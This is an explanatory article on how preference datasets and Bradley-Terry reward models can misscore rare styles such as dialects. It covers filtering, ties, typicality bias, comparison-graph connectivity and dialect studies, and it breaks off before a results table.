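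Asking a model for variety may change its wording more easily than its ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery. By one measure, the number of independent directions in which the embeddings spread rose from 13.8 to 44.8, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The researchers note that the wider spread could come entirely from more varied vocabulary and sentence structure. If so, the result is encouraging for a developer who wants more styles, though disappointing for one who wants new ideas. Nobody in either study checked whether a chatbot's imitation of a dialect or register resembles what real speakers write.

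### Languages and annotators

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build a dataset called Community Alignment. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied answers and one default answer from Llama. The table compares it with five other open datasets. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also supply the details for PRISM and for HH, an early Anthropic dataset. *mR3* (2025) used HelpSteer3 and votes from Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, to train multilingual reward models, and the details for both datasets come from that paper.

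| Dataset | Comparisons | Languages | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | English only | 115 annotators |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 99% English | 1,500 annotators |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 66% not English | 3,603 annotators |
| Arena votes | about 140,000 | 126 languages, 52% English | site users |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | about 40,000 | 13 languages | human annotators |
| *COIG-P* | 1,006,946 | Chinese only | 8 language models |

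A dataset can include many languages but have little data in most of them. English, Polish, Russian and Chinese make up 74% of the Arena votes. The other 122 languages share the remaining 26%, so they average about 0.2% each, or around 300 votes. Those 300 votes are spread across all the topics that speakers of the language asked about and all the registers they used.

The number of annotators can also be misleading. HH had 115, but 28 of them made most of the choices. If those 28 disliked a style, the dataset would reflect their dislike.

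The prompts in preference datasets are also spread unevenly across tasks. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, had a language model label every prompt in five open datasets. In the four that cover more than programming, requests for information made up 37 to 51% of the prompts, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning made up 2 to 6% each. These tasks call for different ways of writing, so a reward model trained on such a mixture learns from much more explanatory prose than playful or conversational text.

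### Filters and discarded ties

The COIG-P documentation shows how many choices go into turning raw prompts into finished comparisons. The developers collected questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites and a civil service exam, and translated others from English datasets. They removed near-duplicates, then dropped badly formed questions and any that Qwen2-72B scored below 5 for how likely a typical user would be to ask them. This left 92,784 questions.

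Eight of the 15 models that wrote the answers also scored them. The developers drew pairs of answers at random and kept a pair only if the scores differed by more than 2 points. Two postgraduate students checked 240 of the resulting comparisons and accepted 91%. The filter therefore keeps pairs where one answer is clearly better, as the developers intended.

Filtering out pairs with small score gaps also removes the pairs that would teach a reward model to ignore style. Suppose a chatty answer and a formal one both tell the user to take a double dose after missing one. A good scorer gives both similarly low scores, so the filter drops the pair. A pair with the same style and opposite advice has a large gap and stays. From the remaining pairs, the reward model can learn that the advice is bad in the styles it sees, but it gets no direct evidence that the chatty and formal versions are equally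 bad.

Developers who rely on human annotators often discard ties, with a similar result. In the MultiPref dataset, two experts and two crowdworkers compared each pair of answers. *ResponseRank* (2025), which tested ways of learning from the strength of preferences, used this dataset but removed pairs in which either text exceeded 1,024 tokens. This removed 6% of the dataset and selected directly for shorter answers. The paper also ignored ties, which made up 26% of the remaining annotations, in both training and evaluation.

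The Bradley-Terry model can make use of a tie. One way is to count it as half a vote for each answer. With a gap of d between the two scores, the loss on the pair is then

loss = −½ log sigmoid(d) − ½ log sigmoid(−d)

which is lowest at d = 0. A tie between two wordings of the same advice would therefore push their scores together. Some ties must be of a quite different kind, such as two answers with different faults, and MultiPref's annotators may have called a tie when they were simply unsure. But a developer who throws away a quarter of the judgements loses the useful ties with the rest.

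Developers also commonly drop data because annotators disagree. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a dataset that covers images and other media as well as text, removed 15% of its samples because the annotators could not agree on the better output. The aim was to keep the labels clear, and a disputed pair is indeed noisy if the annotators share a standard. But if they disagree because some of them like a style that others dislike, removing the pair hides that difference in taste.

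Jiang and colleagues suspected that reward models perform poorly on close or disputed cases because they are trained mostly on clear ones. To test this, they collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. They compared the average human ratings with the scores of six highly ranked reward models. The correlation was substantially weaker among answers of similar quality, and also among answers the annotators disagreed about.

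Some of that drop is expected with any training data. When all the answers in a group have nearly the same average rating, small errors in the ratings or the scores can change their order, so the correlation falls even for a good reward model. The researchers also didn't compare reward models trained with and without disputed pairs. The result fits their explanation but doesn't show that filtering caused the weakness.

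A developer can also filter preference pairs with an existing reward model. Djuhera and colleagues found that one reward model's scores matched the recorded preference in only 70 to 80% of pairs in four of their five datasets. They took the mismatches as a sign of arbitrary labels or nearly identical answers. They then built a mixture, UltraMix, from pairs that met several criteria, including a good prompt and a recorded preference that matched the reward model's scores. UltraMix is 30% smaller than the best of the original datasets, and models trained on it did better on the main benchmarks.

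The filter removed many bad labels. But if the reward model scores an unusual style wrongly, the filter also tends to remove the pairs that contradict those scores and could have corrected the error. Losing these pairs would barely change results on benchmarks made up mainly of common styles.

### Typicality bias

A style that survives generation and filtering still has to win comparisons. Psychologists have long known that people like what is familiar, and that they tend to find text more truthful when it is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators bring the same tendency to preference data. They call it typicality bias and express it in a formula for the reward that annotators' choices reflect:

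r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The researchers use π_ref(y | x), the probability that an untuned language model gives to the answer, as a stand-in for how typical the answer is. α measures the strength of the bias and is zero if annotators do not care about typicality. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it does not affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

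The test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same prompt and correctness rating, the answer with the higher probability per token tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 when GLM 4.5 did, and neither is plausibly due to chance.

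If α applies to the average log-probability per token, in natural logarithms, and the reward follows the Bradley-Terry model, a log-probability gap of 1 raises the more typical answer's chance of winning from 50% to sigmoid(0.57), or 64%. A gap of 1 means that one answer's tokens are on average 2.7 times as probable as the other's, which is a large difference in typicality. The stories that Nik Khah and Bahreini paired for OLMo-2's judges differed by 0.4 on average, which would give 56%.

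Some of this preference for typical answers may not be bias. Answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity, completeness and length. If clearer answers are also more predictable, annotators who rightly reward clarity will seem to reward typicality. The result does show that, among equally correct answers, annotators found the more typical ones more helpful. How much of that preference a developer should want the reward model to learn depends on what belongs in the true reward.

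A base model gives low probability to spellings and phrases that were rare in its training text. An answer in an uncommon dialect will therefore usually count as untypical, even if it sounds natural to people who speak the dialect. Whether annotators mark it down depends on who they are. The estimates from HelpSteer are averages over that dataset's annotators, so they cannot show whether annotators mark down any particular style.

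Typicality bias can feed back into the candidates. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximises the reward has probabilities proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). With the biased reward, and among answers with equal true reward, this becomes

π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose a starting model gives one of two equally good styles a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and that α/β = 1. The exponent is then 2, so the ratio between the styles rises from 9:1 to 81:1, and the rarer style falls from 10% to 1.2% of answers. (The value 1 is only for illustration. The α in this formula multiplies the log-probability of the whole answer, so per-token estimates can't simply replace it.) If the tuned chatbot then supplies candidates for the next dataset, annotators will see the rarer style about an eighth as often.

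Many datasets now use model judges instead of human annotators, and the bias may not carry over to them in the same form. Nik Khah and Bahreini had OLMo-2 and Zephyr models judge pairs of stories written by the other family, and checked at each stage of training whether the judge had come to favour the more predictable story. None of the tuned judges moved in that direction by as much as one percentage point over its base model, although the data are compatible with a shift of up to 2.7 points on an average pair. Training made the judges more sensitive to the length of the stories and the order in which they appeared. The study used only ten prompts and two small model families, so it is weak evidence about judges in general, and it concerns fiction rather than advice.

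A model judge may also favour answers that resemble its own output, according to the COIG-P documentation. The developers used eight judges, which averaged out some individual biases, but any bias shared by all eight would remain.

### Absent styles and losing styles

A style can be missing from the preferred answers either because annotators never saw it or because they saw it and chose something else. The reward model has comparisons involving that style to learn from only in the second case.

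Suppose annotators compare blunt, correct advice about the missed dose with an equally correct friendly answer 400 times and prefer the friendly answer 300 times. The best-fitting reward gap is then ln(300/100), or about 1.1, in favour of the friendly answer. The developer can measure this error by counting wins and losses. Collecting more comparisons from the same annotators will only make the estimate more precise.

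A moderate penalty of this kind need not lead to bad advice. In the earlier example, correct advice scored 1.5 and wrong advice −0.5, a gap of 2. If the penalty for bluntness is subtracted from the content score, blunt correct advice gets 0.4 and still scores above friendly wrong advice. The order reverses only when the penalty exceeds 2, and for that the blunt style would have to lose more than 88% of its comparisons with equally correct answers. To produce such a penalty by itself, typicality bias would need a gap of about 3.5 in log-probability per token, at the α estimated with Llama.

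Filters can make the penalty much larger. If a developer removes every comparison that contradicts an existing reward model, and that model gives blunt answers low scores, the filter may remove the blunt style's 100 wins and keep its 300 losses. The blunt style then loses every remaining comparison. A wider gap in scores always fits such data better, so training keeps widening it until something else stops it, such as the end of the training run.

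An absent style appears in no comparisons, so its score depends entirely on what the reward model has learned from other styles. The score may be too low, as for a losing style, or too high. For the wrong advice about the missed dose, a score that is too high is the more dangerous error, because a style that always loses at least lowers the score of bad advice.

Negatively correlated sampling can bring an absent style into the data for annotators to judge, but it doesn't help a style that they see often and unfairly reject. To correct that, a developer has to change how answers are judged, for example by recruiting annotators who use the style themselves or by asking annotators to rate the advice separately from how it is expressed.

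## What a low training error permits on a rare style

Developers usually can't tell from the training error that a reward model scores wrong advice too highly when the advice is in a style that is rare in the data. The training error is an average over the data, so a large mistake on a tiny part of the data barely changes it. Fluri and colleagues make this argument for answer styles in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025).

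### How little a rare style weighs

Put the scores for the dose question on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that the learned reward equals the true reward for every answer except those in one style. That style has share p, and the learned reward is wrong by d on it. The average absolute error over the data distribution is then

average error = (1 − p) × 0 + p × d = p × d

If the 1,000 styles of the wrong advice are equally common, each has a share of 0.0003. The worst possible mistake on one style, d = 1, gives terrible advice a perfect score but adds only 0.0003 to the average error. A reward model that was off by 0.001 on every answer would have an average error more than three times as large, yet it would almost never confuse good advice with bad.

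(Scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero, so "error" here assumes that someone has already shifted the learned scores to match the true ones on the common answers.)

The figure of 0.0003 is also a share of the answers to just one question. If that question makes up one in 1,000 of the dataset's prompts, the style makes up three in ten million of all the answers, and the mistake adds correspondingly less to the training error.

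Now suppose that a developer knows only the average error, e. Absolute errors are never negative, so the rare style's contribution to the average can't be larger than the average itself. Dividing by p gives

error on the style ≤ e / p

The table shows this limit for three shares. Since no error can exceed 1 on this scale, a limit above 1 guarantees nothing.

| Average error | Share 0.1 | Share 0.01 | Share 0.0003 |
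|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 33 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

An average training error of 0.01 guarantees good scores for a style that makes up a tenth of the data, but it allows any score for a style with a share of 0.0003. The scores for 33 such styles could all be wrong by the whole range at once. If the shares fall in proportion to 1/rank, as in one of the earlier distributions, the scores for the rarest 220 styles could all be that wrong.

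The limit e/p is a worst case, which occurs only when the rare style accounts for all of the error. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, studied models that predict well on average but badly for small groups of people or texts. They give a formula for the worst average loss on any group with a share of at least p:

worst group loss = minimum over η of [ (1/p) × average of max(loss − η, 0) + η ]

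Setting η = 0 gives the limit e/p, and other values of η can give a lower one. For example, if every answer has an error of 0.01, setting η = 0.01 limits the average error of any group, however small, to 0.01. A developer can't tell from the average error alone whether the errors are spread evenly like this or concentrated in a few styles. That would require knowing the error on each answer, and therefore its true reward.

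### The same calculation with the Bradley-Terry loss

Developers train reward models on comparisons, so they see an average Bradley-Terry loss rather than an average error in the scores. In the earlier example, a score gap of 2 gave a loss of 0.127 when it favoured the annotator's choice and 2.127 when it went against it. Reversing a correct gap of 2 therefore costs exactly 2 on a pair where the annotator picks the right advice. If pairs like this make up 0.03% of the data, the reversal raises the average loss by

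0.0003 × 2 = 0.0006

Because annotators make mistakes, the reversal raises the loss by less. With a true gap of 2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 12% of annotators pick the wrong advice. The reversed scores lower the loss by 2 on those pairs and raise it by 2 on the rest. The average increase is therefore (0.88 − 0.12) × 2, or about 1.52 per reversed pair, which adds 0.00046 to the average loss.

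A style appears in a larger share of pairs than of answers, because each pair has two answers. If the answers are independent draws and 70% of them give correct advice, a wrong-advice style that makes up 0.03% of answers is paired with correct advice in 2 × 0.0003 × 0.7 = 0.042% of pairs. The reversal then adds 0.00064 to the training error, so it is still hard to notice even with these refinements.

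A developer also can't compare the loss with zero. Even a perfect reward model has an average loss of 0.365 on pairs with a true gap of 2, because it can't predict which annotators will choose the wrong advice. The same problem remains even if the developer knows the lowest possible average loss for the whole dataset and the reward model is within 0.001 of it. The average excess loss on any group of pairs can't be negative, so the same division applies, and on pairs that make up 0.03% of the data the excess could be as large as 0.001/0.0003 = 3.3. Completely reversing the preference on those pairs would add only 1.52 to their average loss, and an excess of 3.3 would let the wrong advice lead by about 4.2.

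### Held-out tests

Developers also test reward models on comparisons they set aside before training. This catches a reward model that has merely memorised its training data. But if the held-out comparisons come from the same distribution, the rare style is just as rare among them.

Like the training sample, a test set of 10,000 answers to the dose question contains only about three in a style with share 0.0003. The 10,000 answers make 5,000 pairs. Reward models often disagree with annotators on about 30% of pairs, or around 1,500 in this test, so three more disagreements would not be noticeable.

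Random variation between training runs also hides the mistake. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes on the same preference data, changing only the random seeds. On their two sets of human preferences, average validation accuracy was between 66% and 71%, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points between models of the same size. Getting 0.03% of pairs wrong lowers accuracy by at most 0.03 points, a tenth of the smallest standard deviation.

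A bigger test set is a poor remedy. The test would need about nine million comparisons for a drop of 0.03 percentage points from 70% accuracy to equal two standard errors of sampling noise. A developer who already suspects a particular style can test it with only a few dozen answers in that style, but it is hard to know which of the 1,000 styles to suspect.

Suppose a developer checks 10,000 independent answers by hand for gross scoring errors and finds none. By the earlier 3/p rule, the developer can be 95% confident only that such errors affect at most 0.03% of answers, and those could include every answer in one style of the wrong advice.

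Tests of whole chatbots before release can also miss rare failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes the openings of past conversations and has a new model continue them. If the conversations are independent, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a simulation of 1 million.

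*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) partly addresses this problem by extrapolation. The researchers estimate how likely each test query is to trigger a bad behaviour, then measure how the highest of these probabilities grow as the set of queries gets larger. From 1,000 queries they can forecast the worst case among 100,000. A developer could try something similar with reward errors, but the forecast only covers more queries from the same distribution, so it would not apply to a policy that had moved into a style the test set hardly contains.

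### Styles that are never compared

A reward model trained on numerical ratings would also have all of these weaknesses. Training on comparisons adds another, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference in score between compared answers.

Each line in the graph below joins two answers to the dose question that annotators have compared many times. The numbers are the learned scores.

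```
correct, formal (1.5) --------- wrong, formal (-0.5)
         |                               |
correct, chatty (1.5) --------- wrong, chatty (-0.5)

correct, dialect (1.5 + t) ---- wrong, dialect (-0.5 + t)
```

No line connects the dialect answers to the other four, so the loss is the same for every value of t. The right value is 0, but if t is 3, the wrong advice in dialect scores 2.5 and the correct formal advice only 1.5. The reward model still ranks the two dialect answers correctly, and best-of-n will choose the correct one if both are among the candidates. But if the candidates are nine correct formal answers and one wrong dialect answer, it will choose the dialect answer.

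Here the dialect doesn't have to be rare. Even if it made up half of the data, t would still be free as long as annotators only compared dialect answers with each other. This would hardly ever happen if the two answers in each pair were drawn independently, since an answer in a rare style would nearly always be paired with one in another style. But it can easily happen when the prompt determines the style. For example, both answers to a Finnish prompt will usually be in Finnish. The free offset between Finnish and English answers does no harm as long as each prompt gets answers in its own language, but it matters once the policy can choose between languages.

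More data of the same kind would not help. If the items fall into groups that are never compared with each other, no amount of data can rank an item from one group against an item from another (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021, *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) uses the term "partial identifiability" for the general problem that several reward functions can fit even unlimited data equally well.

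How much the scores can vary at a low training error depends on which comparisons the data include. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) covers the extreme case in which the choice probabilities for all pairs are known. Those probabilities determine every score up to a single constant added to all of them, which can't change any ranking. If the answers form two groups with no comparisons between them, each group has its own constant, and the difference between the constants can change how answers in one group rank against answers in the other.

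Developers sometimes have to set even the harmless constant. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the median, which is meaningless if each model has added its own constant to the scores for a prompt. They therefore added a small penalty on the square of the summed scores in each pair, which pulls the scores towards values centred on zero. In the dose graph, this penalty would also set t without any evidence about the advice, and the value would be right only because both groups have equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. If the dialect group had contained only two equally wrong answers, the penalty would have put both at 0, while the wrong formal answer scored −1.

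### How many links are enough

A single comparison between the groups isn't enough to fix t, because a wider gap always fits one-sided results better, as it did for the blunt style that lost every comparison. Bong and Rinaldo restate a condition that Lester Ford published in 1957. The data give a unique set of finite best-fitting scores, apart from the shared constant, only if every way of dividing the items into two groups leaves each group with at least one win against the other.

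Once there are wins in both directions, the precision of t depends on the number of links. If the linked answers are about equally good and each group has many internal comparisons, the standard error of t is roughly 2/√m for m links. With four links it is 1.0, which is half the gap between good and bad advice in this example, and with 100 links it is 0.2.

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, generalise this by treating the graph as an electrical network in which each comparison is a resistor. The main term in their upper bound on the error of a score gap grows with the square root of the effective resistance between the two items, which is the resistance of the whole network measured between them. Adding resistors in parallel lowers the resistance, but if only four links of one unit each connect two dense groups, the resistance between the groups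 stays at about a quarter of a unit or more, even with a million comparisons inside each group.

In *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, Yang and Ma (2026) tested the effect on real votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena. They took the 30 chatbots with the most comparisons and began with a random graph in which each chatbot had ten comparisons. In one version, they then added votes by repeating comparisons within ten fixed groups of three chatbots. In the other, they added votes by pairing chatbots at random across the whole set.

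Both versions ended with 1,650 comparisons, with each chatbot in 110 of them, but the random pairings gave scores closer to those from a separate set of votes. Algebraic connectivity, a standard measure of how well connected a graph is, was 95.0 for the random pairings and 8.0 for the repeated groups. A developer who wants to score an unusual style correctly would therefore do better to compare it with many other styles than to collect more comparisons within it.

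*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the same site, reports a simulation in which seven chatbots with known skill levels played 2,000 matches. When every chatbot could meet every other, the Bradley-Terry ranking matched their true skills. When each could meet only some of the others, the ranking put four of the seven in the wrong places.

### Which reward model training finds

An answer in preference data usually appears in only one comparison, while a chatbot on a leaderboard appears in thousands. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts an arena of 130 chatbots and 1.7 million comparisons with a typical preference dataset, where N answers give only N/2 comparisons. The graph of such a dataset, with answers as nodes and comparisons as edges, consists of disconnected pairs, so the comparisons don't determine the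 offset between the scores in one pair and the scores in another.

Reward models work despite this because they compute scores from features of the text, so a comparison between two answers also affects the scores of other answers with similar features. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, include these connections in their graph of preference data. Besides the lines for human comparisons, they draw lines between answers whose rewards are related before any human judgement, for example because the pretrained language model represents them as similar in meaning.

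Such a strong connection between "double the dose" in dialect and in formal English would keep t close to 0. The free offset in the dose graph therefore assumes a model that can give the dialect any score, which a real network may not be able to do. But the connection comes from the pretrained model, and no annotator has checked that it is right for this advice.

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's predicted preferences approach the true ones as the data grow, if the true reward varies smoothly with the features and several other conditions hold. This is reassuring about common answers, but the guarantee is for the average error over the data, so it is again weaker by a factor of 1/p for a style that makes up a share p of the data.

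A low training error is compatible with mistakes on a rare style, but that doesn't mean training will produce them. The loss doesn't favour such mistakes, because for any pair that has some probability of appearing, the expected loss is lowest when the reward gap is correct. A mistake can survive if the sample happens to lack the style, if training stops too early, or if the network can't correct it without doing worse elsewhere. It may also never arise, because the network may recognise the bad advice in any wording.

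Evidence suggests that preference data don't fully determine what a reward model learns. Eisenstein and colleagues compared pairs of their reward models by having each model pick the best of 16 answers. When the two models came from different pretraining runs, they picked different answers more than half the time, even though their accuracy on held-out data was nearly the same. Some of these disagreements must have been between answers of almost equal quality, and a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong.

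Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, changed the base model instead. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings, then had them score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma version did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower.

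With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both. The experiment tested single words about values rather than advice in different styles, and it did not vary how rare those words were in the preference data. It shows that the starting model can influence scores that the comparisons don't determine, but it doesn't establish that rarity caused the differences.

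## How reward models score styles they have seldom seen

The worst cases in the previous section assume that a reward model can assign any score to any style. A real network is more constrained because it computes scores from features that different styles share. If it represents advice to take a double dose the same way in dialect and formal English, it can score the dialect answer correctly even if annotators never saw an answer in dialect.

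This is the best reason to expect little trouble from rare styles. A small linear example shows when it holds and when it fails.

### Content features and style features

The last layer of a typical reward model computes a weighted sum of the network's internal features, so a linear model is a fair sketch of that step. Let one feature represent the advice about the forgotten tablet. It is +1 when an answer advises against a double dose and −1 when it recommends one. Let another represent some aspect of style, with a value of 1 when the aspect is present and 0 when it is absent. The score is

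score = 0.5 + w × content + v × style

With w = 1 and v = 0, correct advice scores 1.5 and wrong advice −0.5 in every style, as in the earlier examples.

Suppose an answer is written in a dialect that appears in no training pair. Its score depends on how well the network detects the advice and on whether the dialect activates a style feature that has a nonzero weight. If the network detects the advice only half as strongly, the content feature shrinks from ±1 to ±0.5.

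| What happens in the unseen dialect | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Network recognises the advice, dialect has no weight | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Network half recognises the advice | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Network does not recognise the advice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Network recognises the advice, dialect has weight −2.5 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Network recognises the advice, dialect has weight +2.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

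When the network loses track of the advice, both scores drift towards the middle, so wrong advice scores too high and correct advice too low. (The middle is 0.5 only because of the constant in the formula. A real network could fall back on some other value for text it can't interpret.)

A style weight adds the same amount to the scores of correct and wrong advice in the dialect, so it never changes which of the two scores higher. But with a weight of +2.5, wrong advice in dialect scores 2.0, more than correct advice in a common style.

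These faults show up in different tests. Recognition failure lowers accuracy on pairs within a style, but a style weight does not. To find a style weight, a researcher has to score the same answers in two styles and compare the scores. The test needs good answers as well as bad ones, because the scores of bad answers would also rise if the network failed to detect their flaws.

### How a style acquires a weight

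In the linear example, a feature that never appears in the training pairs keeps its initial weight. If that weight is zero, the model scores the unseen dialect exactly right. The offset that the comparisons did not determine in the earlier dialect example is then also zero.

Real dialects rarely consist entirely of new features, though. A dialect's spellings may resemble careless typing, and if annotators usually reject careless answers, the reward model can give the dialect lower scores too. Similarly, it might give higher scores to an unusual style full of technical terms if annotators usually prefer answers that contain them.

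Suppose that in every training pair the correct answer has headings and the wrong answer has none. The answers differ by 2 in the content feature and by 1 in the style feature, so if the model gives these features weights w and v, the gap between their scores is 2w + v. If the best-fitting gap is 2, then w = 1 and v = 0 fit perfectly, but so do w = 0 and v = 2, which reward headings and ignore content. Gradient descent from zero weights changes the weights in proportion to the feature differences, and ends at w = 0.8 and v = 0.4. A correct answer without headings then still beats a wrong answer with them, but by 1.2 instead of the gap of 2 in the training pairs.

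If six such style features all accompany correct advice, the same procedure gives w = 0.4 and v = 0.2 for each feature. Wrong advice with all six features then scores 0.4 higher than correct advice with none, even though no model could fit the training pairs better.

Matched pairs prevent this. When both answers have the same style, the gap is 2w, so w must be 1 and the style features have nothing left to explain. All styles share the same w, so the matched pairs can be in any style. A developer doesn't need them in all 1,000, as long as the network reads the advice equally well in every style, which is hard to check from the preference data alone.

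### Scores that are too low and scores that are too high

If a reward model scores a rare style too low, it ranks good answers in that style below worse answers in common ones. Best-of-n sampling then discards the good answers, and training makes the policy less likely to write them. If the style is a dialect, people who use it get replies in a different one. The error also tends to become harder to detect, because a policy that has stopped using a style produces no more examples to check.

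If a reward model scores a rare style too high, bad advice in that style can get through a safety filter or beat a good answer in best-of-n sampling. In training, the error rewards the policy whenever it gives bad advice in that style. Scoring a style too high is more dangerous than scoring it too low, but also easier to discover, since the policy may start to use the style often enough for people to notice.

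### Every word in the vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models on rare text without hand-picking examples. Nine of the models came from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, including word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code. There were about 256,000 tokens for models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3.

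The researchers then tested whether reward models gave higher scores to more frequent English words. They also used two variants of the question, one asking for the best thing ever and the other for the worst. Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, so they repeated the analysis, controlling for how positive each word is. The table shows how many of the ten reward models scored frequent words significantly higher.

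| Question | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The control removes most of the effect for "best" and none of it for "worst". These counts measure how many reward models show the effect, not how large it is. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suspect that the base model's word probabilities carry over into the reward. A later study by Christian and colleagues makes this more plausible, because it traced differences between Llama and Gemma reward models to differences in the probabilities their base models gave the same words.

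The word frequencies came from a reference work on written and spoken English, not from the preference data, so the result doesn't show that words rare in the preference data score lower. Different words also usually give different answers. "Freedom" and "love" differ in content, so a reward model may rightly score one above the other.

Changing only the capital letters comes closer to a pure change of style. One reward model built on Llama 3.2 gave "LOVE" 3.25, "Love" 2.67 and "love" 2.28. Given the gap between "LOVE" and "love", the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the capitals would be preferred 72% of the time. A model from the same developer, built on Gemma 2, scored all three within 0.3 of one another. This second model can also give rare words very high scores. It scored "felicity" above lower-case "love", and scored nearly as high "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation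 that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

The reward models' rankings differed a good deal. The researchers had the models rank about 7,500 things, people and concepts from a website where visitors vote on which of two items they rank higher. The average Kendall correlation between two reward models was 0.55, meaning they put about 78% of pairs in the same order (ignoring ties). The average correlation between a reward model and the website's visitors was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while one ranked "Sports bra" first and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

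Some of the low scores look like the inherited penalties in the linear example. The website's visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, but the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that the names of minority groups appear mostly in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data, so the names alone lower the score. They did not check the training data, and the visitors are not a representative sample. The explanation could hold even if the names were common, as long as they appeared mostly in such answers.

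### African American Language

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 comparisons without code from RewardBench and converted both the prompts and the answers into this variety with two sets of rules. One set changes the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and the other changes spellings to reflect pronunciation.

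All 17 reward models were less accurate on the converted pairs, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In the linear example, a drop like this means that the network's score reflects the content less accurately. In one of the researchers' cases, which is close to the missed dose, a user asks for help interpreting blood test results. In mainstream English, a reward model gave the higher score to an answer that recommended a health professional, but after the conversion it gave the higher score to one that cheerfully offered to review the results.

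The researchers also compared the scores of the same answers in the two varieties. This test is most useful when the prompt is held fixed, because a difference that applies to every answer to a prompt doesn't affect their ranking. With a prompt in African American Language, all 17 models scored the mainstream version of the answer higher. The effect sizes ran from 0.34 to 0.85, where 1 means that the average difference equals one standard deviation. With a mainstream prompt they ran from 0.39 to 0.96, so matching the user's dialect did little to reduce the gap.

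The conversion to African American Language may be partly responsible for these scores, which look too low. Linguistics students who speak the dialect rated social media posts converted with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness. The rules turn "upload" into "uploat", for instance, which a reader could easily mistake for a typo. A reward model that penalizes misspellings would give such answers lower scores even if it scored the dialect accurately as people write it.

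The results for human writing support this worry. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 texts in African American Language, mostly tweets, and human rewrites of them in mainstream English. Six reward models scored the rewrites significantly higher, nine scored the originals significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. Most differences were small. But tweets are a poor stand-in for a chatbot's answers, and these had no prompt, so this test doesn't overturn the other one. A good test would need people who speak the dialect to write answers to real prompts.

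Mire and colleagues estimated how common African American Language was in the training data. They sampled up to 30,000 texts from each public preference dataset behind the 17 models and ran a classifier that estimates how much a text resembles the dialect. Scores were low throughout, and the researchers consider this scarcity a plausible partial cause of the lower accuracy. The data fit that explanation, but the dialect was scarce for all of the models, and nobody trained a version on more of it for comparison.

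The classifier's scores also give reason to doubt that the converted texts resemble natural writing in the dialect. The human-written tweets and transcripts averaged 0.39, the original RewardBench answers 0.06, and the converted answers only 0.10. By this measure, the conversion closed about an eighth of the gap between the original answers and the human-written texts. The reward models may have scored a style that nobody writes in, which would be even rarer than the dialect.

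### When the dialect is in the question

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), a more recent study, found a much less consistent pattern. It tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,200 reasoning problems. Each problem appeared in standard American English and in African American English, with an identical answer for both versions. A reward model that responded only to meaning would give that answer the same score both times.

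Eight of the ten models showed a significant difference, but its direction depended on the kind of problem. A positive number in this table means a higher score after the standard version of the question.

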